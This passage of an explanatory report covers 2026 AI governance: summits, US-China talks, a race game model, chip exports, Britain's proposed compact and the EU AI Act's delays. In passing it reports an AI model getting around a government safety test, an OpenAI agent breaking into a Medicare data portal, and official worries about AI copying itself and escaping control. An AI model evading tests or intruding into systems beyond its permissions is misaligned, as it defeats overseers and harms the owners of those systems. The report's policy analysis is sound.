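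Conner wants Congress to let presidents restrict a dangerous model temporarily, if they disclose the decision and companies can challenge it in court. He also suggests that Congress might be able to overrule them. The Atlantic Council also favours legislation, because a future president could abandon Trump's framework as quickly as Trump abandoned Biden's order, or keep it and use it against different companies.

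## AI safety in summits and in US-China relations

A US president can sign an international declaration on AI without asking Congress, as long as it creates no legal duties. Governments have agreed on several such declarations since 2023. Safety was the main subject of the first but only one of seven headings in the latest, and the American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss the most serious risks with each other instead.

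### Four summits

| Summit | Place of safety in the main text | Who signed | Who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Main subject | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No participating country |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | One of three aims, with innovation and inclusion | Leaders' declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU | China took part but did not sign |
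| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | One of several priorities | About 60 countries, including China and India | The US and Britain |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | One of seven "pillars" | More than 80 countries, including the US, China, Britain and Russia | No leading AI power |

At Bletchley Park, governments issued a declaration warning that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anybody intended it. The declaration imposed no duties, but both American and Chinese officials accepted its description of the danger. The governments also commissioned a scientific report on the risks.

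The Seoul summit came closest to setting practical limits. Ministers agreed to work out the point at which a model's risks would become severe. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its severe risks below thresholds that the companies would set themselves.

France then widened the agenda to include jobs, culture and the environment, and India focused on access and economic growth. The New Delhi signatories called for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" but made no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Daily Sabah lists 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) gives 88 countries, apparently by including the organisations, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration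 on AI Impact* gives 91 countries and organisations.

The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi while the content on safety shrank. This does not prove that governments had stopped worrying about safety, because a text on seven subjects with no duties attached is easier to sign than one about catastrophe. Some of the more consequential business in New Delhi took place outside the declaration. Fortune (2026) reported that India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure chip supplies and counter Chinese AI. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

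### Vance's speech in Paris

Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He promised that the United States would stay ahead in AI, avoid heavy regulation, keep models free of ideological bias and make sure workers benefited.

Vance distrusted safety rules partly because he thought strict regulation could kill an industry that had barely begun. He criticised European laws on privacy and online content for burdening smaller companies. He argued that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would protect the public or the company. He also warned other countries against buying cheap technology from authoritarian states, which could use it to gain a hold on the buyers' infrastructure. He accepted that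 some safety concerns would remain, but he wanted governments to concentrate on building AI.

The United States then declined to sign the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. It published no detailed explanation, so Vance's speech is the best evidence of its reasons. The statement's title included "inclusive" and "sustainable", words that the Trump administration was removing from domestic policy.

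Britain refused to sign for a different reason. A government spokesman said that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. He denied that Britain was following Washington, though critics suspected that it wanted to please Trump. Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which is consistent with both its stated objection and the critics' suspicion.

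The two countries refused for nearly opposite reasons. Vance thought governments were too worried about AI, while Britain wanted more in the text about its dangers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who shared Britain's complaint, called the summit a missed opportunity.

### Safety and access in developing countries

Many developing countries also object that the safety agenda deals with the side effects of a technology they can hardly obtain. A few rich countries have 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital, according to World Bank figures quoted in Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) Chinese essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). A government without data centres or training data in its own languages gains little from a limit on frontier training. If the leading countries write the rules now, it may also have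 to meet standards later that it had no part in setting.

South Africa, Brazil and India made this case in the G20, a group of large economies. At the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, leaders called for "development-oriented" AI and for help with digital infrastructure, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. The United States did not attend, partly because of its dispute with South Africa, and declined to join the declaration.

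The objection is strong against an agenda that covers only safety, but it does not show that poorer countries have less to fear from AI. Qing Yuan describes AI-assisted attacks on water and electricity systems in several cities in 2026, and a city with few security engineers would find such an attack harder to stop. Voters in these countries also do not necessarily rank the two aims as their governments do. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, people in India, Brazil and South Africa preferred proposals aimed at safety to those aimed at innovation.

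The United Nations (UN) offers these governments more influence than an invitation-only summit does. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to review existing research on AI and publish a yearly report. It also created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state, and scheduled the first two for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body has the power to regulate, and both deal only with non-military AI. The United States nevertheless voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026 because it objects to UN control over AI, but the assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2.

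### The race argument

American politicians often cite China when they reject limits on AI, as Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson did in September 2026. Senator Ted Cruz said the same month that if there were going to be killer robots, he would "rather they be American killer robots". Chinese officials also reject a slowdown, which they regard as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance", according to Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes both Cruz and Wang.

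A simple game shows how this works. Suppose each government decides once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back its AI developers or race. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for now.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
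| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The table assumes that the winner gains a lasting advantage and that racing endangers only the loser. People who fear a loss of control dispute the second assumption, since an AI that escaped from an American laboratory would threaten Americans too. Their view can be included by subtracting *d* points, the expected harm from a disaster, from both countries' scores if either one races. Racing against a rival who holds back is then worth 4 − *d*. If *d* is greater than 1, this is less than the 3 points each country gets when both hold back, so neither government would want to cheat a partner it trusted.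 But if the rival races, the disaster may happen anyway, and racing (2 − *d*) still beats holding back (1 − *d*).

The decision now depends on trust. If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, the two choices are worth:

- Holding back: 3*p* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)
- Racing: (4 − *d*)*p* + (2 − *d*)(1 − *p*)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves *pd* − 1, so a government should hold back when *pd* is greater than 1. If a disaster counts for 2 points, the government must be more than 50% sure that its rival will hold back, and if it counts for 4, more than 25% sure. A government that counts a disaster as less than 1 point should race however much it trusts its rival.

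One reply to the race argument is that evidence that AI could escape control increases *d*, and another is that verification increases *p*. Inspectors could count advanced chips and look for large data centres, whose power supplies are difficult to hide. They would find it much harder to learn what the chips were computing, or whether researchers had found a way to do more with fewer chips. Neither government would want a rival's inspectors near its secrets. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* (2026), senior American officials doubted that anybody could enforce or verify an agreement with China.

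The game also leaves out that governments make such choices repeatedly, so they can start with a small limit and abandon it if the other side cheats. It leaves out, too, that a second racer may add to the danger. If it added more than one point, a government would do better to hold back even while its rival raced. The players are also not equal. Trump puts the American lead at a year or more. Amodei would use such a lead to slow down safely, whereas Trump wants to protect it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes an agreement harder to reach.

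Some scholars question whether governments are in an AI race. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of race or rivalry about AI governance. But such documents are poor evidence of how governments behave, because diplomats write them to avoid offending anybody. The historian Niall Ferguson looked at behaviour and saw two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers. In June 2026 he found little sign of an arms control agreement (Ferguson, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*).

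### What China has proposed and required

In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation to set rules and help countries share the technology. President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, after Trump had flown home. Xi presented it as a way to make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The organisation was founded in Shanghai in 2026. It answers the complaint about access better than the safety summits did, and gives China a central place in writing the rules.

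At home, Chinese regulators have planned for losing control of AI since 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversaw a safety framework that September whose drafters could not rule out that a future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for power. A 2025 version added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to the scenario and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, under which developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control* reports that the Chinese standards also allow outside safety assessments, though China, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed permanent monitors inside companies.

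Chinese developers have the same technical problem as American ones. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the barriers of a British government test.

### How much Chinese warnings reveal

On 13 September 2026, in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI and national security. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the essay matched private thinking inside Xi's government about AI's growing risks.

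However, Chen was mostly worried about what people might do with AI. The Chinese-language World Journal's (世界新聞網) *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* lists his six threats: political rumours and deepfakes, cyberattacks, espionage, foreign technology monopolies, rules that lag behind the technology, and military AI. He named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as dangers to Chinese networks. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, concluded that Beijing treats AI safety as a contest with foreign powers and will not give up control of data or political security for an international agreement. Catherine Thorbecke similarly argued in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear is that AI could help people tear society apart.

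Two months later, on 16 November, Qing Yuan's essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, came much closer to Western warnings. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage on 27 November in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?").

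Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely. Most of the essay concerns unequal access, fragmented institutions and American policy, and it does not call for slower development. Qing Yuan suggests starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health.

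The essay is good evidence that a Chinese official may now discuss human extinction in print without embarrassing the Party, but weaker evidence of what the leadership would give up to prevent it. The agent guidelines are better evidence of that because they place expectations on Chinese companies, and a Chinese offer to accept inspections would be stronger evidence still.

### The Trump-Xi meetings

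Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing that spring they agreed to begin talks on AI safety, but progress was slow. Trump had limited ambitions for the subject at their September summit in Washington, writing beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

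The summit produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and reported that both leaders had accepted the new term, but the Chinese text called it an AI dialogue (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a leader should not open its technology to a rival (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

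An incident channel doesn't require either side to slow down, which is probably why they could agree on it. It addresses a narrower danger than those the race creates. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an attack and retaliate, which a quick warning could prevent.

The channel will work only if the governments hear about incidents themselves. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic systems that make large companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for seriousness, he said. The United States had no general federal reporting requirement of this kind, because Congress had passed neither the Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act. The White House could therefore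 learn of a break-in from its victim, as the public did in the Hugging Face case.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for cooperation against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions, as jacquesthibs reports. China's short record of the meeting contained little more detail. Still, Trump's claim contrasted with his position in September, when he had dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China.

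### The quarrel over Nvidia's chips

A government that refuses to regulate AI for fear of losing the AI race to China also has a reason to keep advanced chips out of China, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them. The American company Nvidia makes most of the best ones. Yet in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

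Supporters of chip sales to China argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take business from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Opponents reply that buyers get computing power now, when it matters most, and can still switch to Chinese chips later. Trump seems to accept part of each argument. He told Fox News that Nvidia might sell its newer Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

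Licensing records released in November 2026 by Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May. They included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None had been delivered by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China, Lau and colleagues report.

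A scandal gave the dispute far more publicity than export licences usually get. Huang resigned on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. US officials suspected she was a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later, after Trump and Vance pressed it to. Democrats promised investigations. Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

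On 16 November the Commerce Department also moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures. Manufacturers need rare earths for magnets and electronics, and China had earlier used its control of them as leverage. Doing so again could wreck a trade truce due to last until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

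Chip controls could both help and hinder AI safety policy. They could lengthen the lead that Amodei wants to use to slow down, but Qing Yuan blames them for the distrust that has blocked joint risk assessment and limits on military AI. In terms of the game, controls reduce what the leader loses by holding back, but they also make each side less confident that the other will hold back too.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

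Andy Burnham, the British prime minister since July 2026, wants the G20 to agree on common AI safeguards when Britain hosts its summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. In September 2026 he announced a plan to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency, a week after King Charles gathered industry leaders in Scotland to discuss shared principles. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026) reports that Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups drew up principles that each country then put into practice.

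On 30 November he gave a parliamentary committee the outline of a "Manchester Compact". According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, it has four parts:

- Humans stay in control of AI systems and can intervene when something goes wrong.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts assess how well companies manage those risks.
- The public shares in the benefits, including in science and medicine.

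The last part may help win over countries that found earlier safety texts too narrow. The other parts resemble what American and Chinese officials have already accepted in some form. The companies at the White House promised outside audits in September, and Xi regularly calls for human control.

Burnham based his warning on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. Its experts were "highly uncertain", but they believed AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. They found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute planned to publish proposed technical standards before the December 2026 G20 meeting in Miami, to give governments something more specific than principles to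 discuss.

It is harder to get both Washington and Beijing to sign. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, describes an American administration that resists international regulation and British officials who are unsure what form the compact will take. One person familiar with the discussions suggested something like a "coalition of the willing". Twenty countries and the EU set a precedent in September when they signed a declaration on human control without the United States or China. A coalition could set common testing standards and require AI sold in its members' markets to meet them. But it could not limit what American and Chinese companies train at home, and a company can run a dangerous model internally without selling it.

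## The politics of AI regulation in Europe, Britain and other countries

Through its Manchester Compact, Britain would ask other governments to accept AI safeguards that it has not yet put into its own law. The European Union (EU) has had an AI law since 2024, and its politicians have spent much of the time since arguing about when the strictest parts should take effect. They argue more about competitiveness than about human extinction, and their votes do not split into two camps as American ones often do.

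### How the AI Act sorts systems

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It modelled the law on product safety rules, so a company's duties depend mainly on what its system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk:** The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and mass collection of face images from the internet to build recognition databases.
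- **High risk:** This level includes software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. Providers must control the risks, document how the system works and show that it meets the rules before they sell it.
- **Limited risk:** People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot or looking at AI-generated content.
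- **Minimal risk:** Most other software, such as spam filters, has no special duties.

The Commission's main example of harm is a person whom software rejects for a job or a public benefit. Often nobody can find out why the software rejected the person, who therefore cannot show that the decision was unfair.

Sorting by use does not work well for a general-purpose model, which may write a poem for one customer and rank job applicants for another, so legislators added separate duties for developers of such models after ChatGPT's release. All these developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and in California's SB 53. Developers of those models must also test them for dangerous behaviour,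 reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI nearly failed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing them with codes of conduct, partly to protect young European developers such as France's Mistral. The three governments gave way in the final negotiations that December.

### From pride to a dispute about competitiveness

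The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, said that "Europe has the ability to set the tone worldwide", according to DW's *European Parliament gives final approval to landmark AI law* (2024). Companies around the world had already adapted to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and many supporters expected the Act to spread in the same way.

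Six months later Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's weak growth that the Commission had requested. In it he partly blamed complicated digital rules for holding European technology companies back. In a speech the following September, Draghi (2025), in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, called the AI Act a source of uncertainty and proposed pausing the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks". He thought regulators should judge models afterwards, by their real abilities and demonstrated risks. But he said that the Act's first bans had caused no major complications, and that a code of practice for general-purpose models, signed by most large developers, had clarified their responsibilities.

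On 3 July 2025 the heads of nearly 50 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, called for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act's rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Their letter came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business alliance led by the investment firm General Catalyst. They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and objected that the general-purpose duties would start in August although the code of practice had not yet appeared.

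The Polish government had also drafted proposals that included a possible delay, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2025), and France and Germany later backed the Commission's simplification plan. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that the Commission at first refused a general grace period. The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, but on 19 November the Commission proposed delaying those for high-risk systems.

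### The Digital Omnibus

An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. The Commission's Digital Omnibus package covered privacy, data and cybersecurity as well as AI, but legislators separated the AI part and hurried it through because the main high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The new law took effect on 27 July, six days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

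The Commission had wanted to start the high-risk duties only once technical standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose fixed dates instead. The duties will apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year. The companies had asked for a two-year delay, and they got none for general-purpose models.

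The law made several smaller concessions. Companies must now support their staff in learning about AI instead of ensuring that they know enough. Some relief for small businesses now covers somewhat larger ones, and makers of machinery will mostly follow their own industry's safety rules. A narrower definition of "safety component" leaves more products out of the high-risk group. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that software meant only for convenience, efficiency or better performance does not have a safety function.

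Other parts of the omnibus made the Act stricter. In early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, caused outrage by making sexualised images of real women and children. Legislators responded with a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general-purpose image generators if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office more power, including over some systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models.

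### How the party groups voted

Members of the European Parliament sit in groups of like-minded national parties. The table compares the vote on the AI Act in March 2024 with the final vote on the omnibus on 16 June 2026. The figures for the first vote are from HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and those for the second are from its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Percentages are of members who voted, including those who abstained.

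| Group | For the AI Act, 2024 | For the omnibus, 2026 | Against the omnibus | Abstained on the omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 14% | 20% | 76% | 5% |
| Greens | 91% | 76% | 4% | 20% |
| Socialists and Democrats | 99% | 88% | 3% | 9% |
| Renew (liberals) | 90% | 84% | 0% | 16% |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 97% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 64% | 17% | 0% | 83% |
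| Identity and Democracy (2024), Patriots for Europe (2026) | 77% | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | Did not exist | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The omnibus passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The four groups from the Greens to the centre-right cast 373 of the votes in favour, and the three groups furthest to the right accounted for 135 of the abstentions.

Many of those who abstained wanted to weaken the Act further. Piotr Müller, a Polish conservative, said his group would abstain because the law did not simplify the rules enough, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Patriots had the same complaint, and their motion to reject the deal failed by 468 votes to 135. The Greens and the Left objected that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act, though they welcomed the ban on "nudification"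 apps. That ban may explain why most Greens voted for a delay they disliked.

The left and right of the European Parliament therefore divide over AI regulation along roughly the same lines as Democrats and Republicans. But the European centre is large enough to reach a compromise without the left or the right. In March, Parliament approved its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026). Over the next three months, support fell by 146 votes, while opposition rose by only 12.

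Opponents cast only 12% of the votes for or against the omnibus, compared with 43% of those on the present Commission and 35% of those on an interim report on the EU's long-term budget. Parliament approved the Commission by 370 votes to 282 in November 2024 and the budget report by 370 to 201 in April 2026, according to Sieps' *The Centre Is Holding* (2026).

The drop in the right's support between 2024 and 2026 does not prove that its members changed their minds, because voters elected a new Parliament in June 2024 and the two votes were on different questions. Nationality also mattered. Of the 73 French members who voted in each case, 65 supported the AI Act but only seven supported the omnibus, although the French government had backed the plan. Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* reports that French liberals and Socialists largely abstained. Their groups as a whole voted heavily in favour.

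### The case for simplifying the Act

The strongest reason for a delay was practical. The high-risk rules are broad, and the technical standards meant to tell companies how to meet them were late. So were many of the national bodies that would check compliance. The Commission also missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament backs delaying AI Act deadlines for biometrics, high-risk applications*. Without a delay, a hospital supplier might have paid for tests in 2026 and then had to repeat them when the standard appeared.

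Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who steered the omnibus through Parliament, argued that Europe should not "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products". Draghi argued more broadly that Europe is falling behind. He said that American developers had produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, Chinese developers 15 and European developers three.

Those numbers are poor evidence against the AI Act, because none of its duties applied before February 2025. Investors might have stayed away because they expected the rules, but Draghi suggested other causes in his speech, including expensive energy, a shortage of capital and a market divided among 27 countries. He also cited research that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, had raised the cost of data for European companies by about 20% compared with American ones. That is an argument for changing the GDPR, which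 the AI part of the omnibus left largely unchanged.

### The case for keeping it

Defenders of the Act can answer that the omnibus makes the people the Act was meant to protect wait longer. An applicant rejected by biased software in 2027 will have fewer ways to find out why. Companies that prepared on time gain nothing from their effort, and once legislators have moved a deadline, others may expect them to move it again.

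The Act's centrist defenders accepted the delay to save the rest of the law. InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026) reports that Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal who led the work for the civil liberties committee, said the changes kept the Act's architecture and strengthened its safeguards where possible. The text largely supports him. White & Case likewise told its business clients that the extra time "does not materially reduce the work required".

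Some critics thought the changes to the Act did too little. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, called them "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that legislators only gave themselves more time. If she is right, the same dispute will return before December 2027.

The number of companies a rule covers may matter as much to its survival as how strict it is. The EU's high-risk rules affect thousands of ordinary businesses, while its strictest general-purpose rules affect a few laboratories, and legislators delayed only the high-risk rules. The American states had a similar experience. Colorado's broad law never took effect in its original form, while California's narrower SB 53 started on time.

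### Did Washington force the change?

The Trump administration treats European digital rules as trade barriers. In August 2025 Trump threatened countries with tariffs and limits on chip exports if he considered their digital taxes or regulations unfair to American companies. On 24 November, five days after the Commission proposed the omnibus, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ministers in Brussels that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs depended on changes to the EU's digital rules. A month later, the State Department barred Thierry Breton from entering the United States. Breton was the EU's industry commissioner when the AI Act passed, but the department's complaint concerned the EU's law on online content.

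Europeans had reason to take such threats seriously. Draghi said dependence on American defence was one reason given for accepting a trade deal "largely on American terms". The Greens' and the Left's charge of blackmail could therefore refer to Washington as well as industry.

American pressure probably made the changes in the omnibus easier to adopt rather than caused them, because European business and governments had enough reasons of their own to want them. The omnibus delayed the rules on high-risk systems, which matter a great deal to European banks, manufacturers and software companies, whose leaders had publicly asked for a delay. American companies that sell such systems also benefited. But the EU left the general-purpose duties in place, although most of the leading developers they cover are American, and gave the AI Office more power over those developers.

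### Which duties apply in December 2026

| Part of the AI Act | Start | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | February 2025 | Yes |
| Support for staff's knowledge of AI | February 2025, softened in July 2026 | Yes |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Yes, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
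| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | Yes |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | No |

The Commission can fine a general-purpose developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $7 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $210 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

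### Britain's missing AI bill

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to place binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models. It won the election that July, and the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans, mentioned such legislation but did not name a bill. Ministers delayed a draft, partly to see what the new Trump administration would do. By mid-2025 they were discussing a broader bill that might also settle a bitter copyright dispute between AI companies and artists. More than two years after the election, they had still not introduced a bill.

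On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses of Parliament, called for an AI bill. Its Labour chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose", according to the UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee proposed heavier duties for riskier systems, a ban on some uses and a single regulator with the power to impose penalties, all of which resemble the EU's approach. It also complained that no regulator can test a model before release or stop a dangerous one, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The AI Security Institute can test models only with the developers' permission.

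The committee had prepared its report before that month's alarm, but the report appeared two days after Dario Amodei called for AI development to slow, and the timing helped it get attention. LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns* covered both the report and Amodei's call. Committees in the House of Commons also took an interest, and one invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to an urgent hearing in October on whether the law should require independent safety tests.

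British politicians disagree about AI regulation within the governing party as much as between parties. Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, urged Burnham to sign the Finnish-led declaration on human control of AI, which calls for compulsory testing of frontier models before release. Jones suspected that the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington because the AI Security Institute has special access to American models. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, went further, wanting a global treaty to pause superintelligent AI, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. The Conservatives relied on existing regulators when they were in government, but a Conservative peer, Chris Holmes, has twice introduced a private member's bill to create an AI authority.

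Burnham said he was looking for a "sweet spot" between being a "doom monger" and welcoming AI without more guardrails, and that he wanted to assure Trump of this. He has since chosen to seek agreement on international principles before pursuing a British bill. That order has some logic, because Britain is a small market and a developer that disliked a British testing rule could release its model there late or not at all. Developers might also give the institute less voluntary access to their models if it became an enforcer.

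The argument for acting sooner is that international talks may take years and produce nothing binding. Sobel's committee wanted protections before the risks became reality. A British law could also cover matters that need no foreign agreement, such as telling people when AI was used in deciding their benefit claim. The government's reply to the committee was due by 14 November but had not appeared by 17 November.

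### Australia, South Korea and Canada

Australia's Labor government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. The minister behind them, Ed Husic, lost his post after the 2025 election. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, then recommended pausing the proposal, warning that new rules could hold back growth. In December 2025 the government released a national AI plan that dropped the guardrails and relied on existing laws and a new safety institute.

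The government's tone changed after ministers learned in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning a crackdown, the magazine Information Age reported. Within about two years, ministers of the same party had proposed strict rules, abandoned them and begun to reconsider. Economic advice and the breach of a trusted public service explain these changes better than party ideology does.

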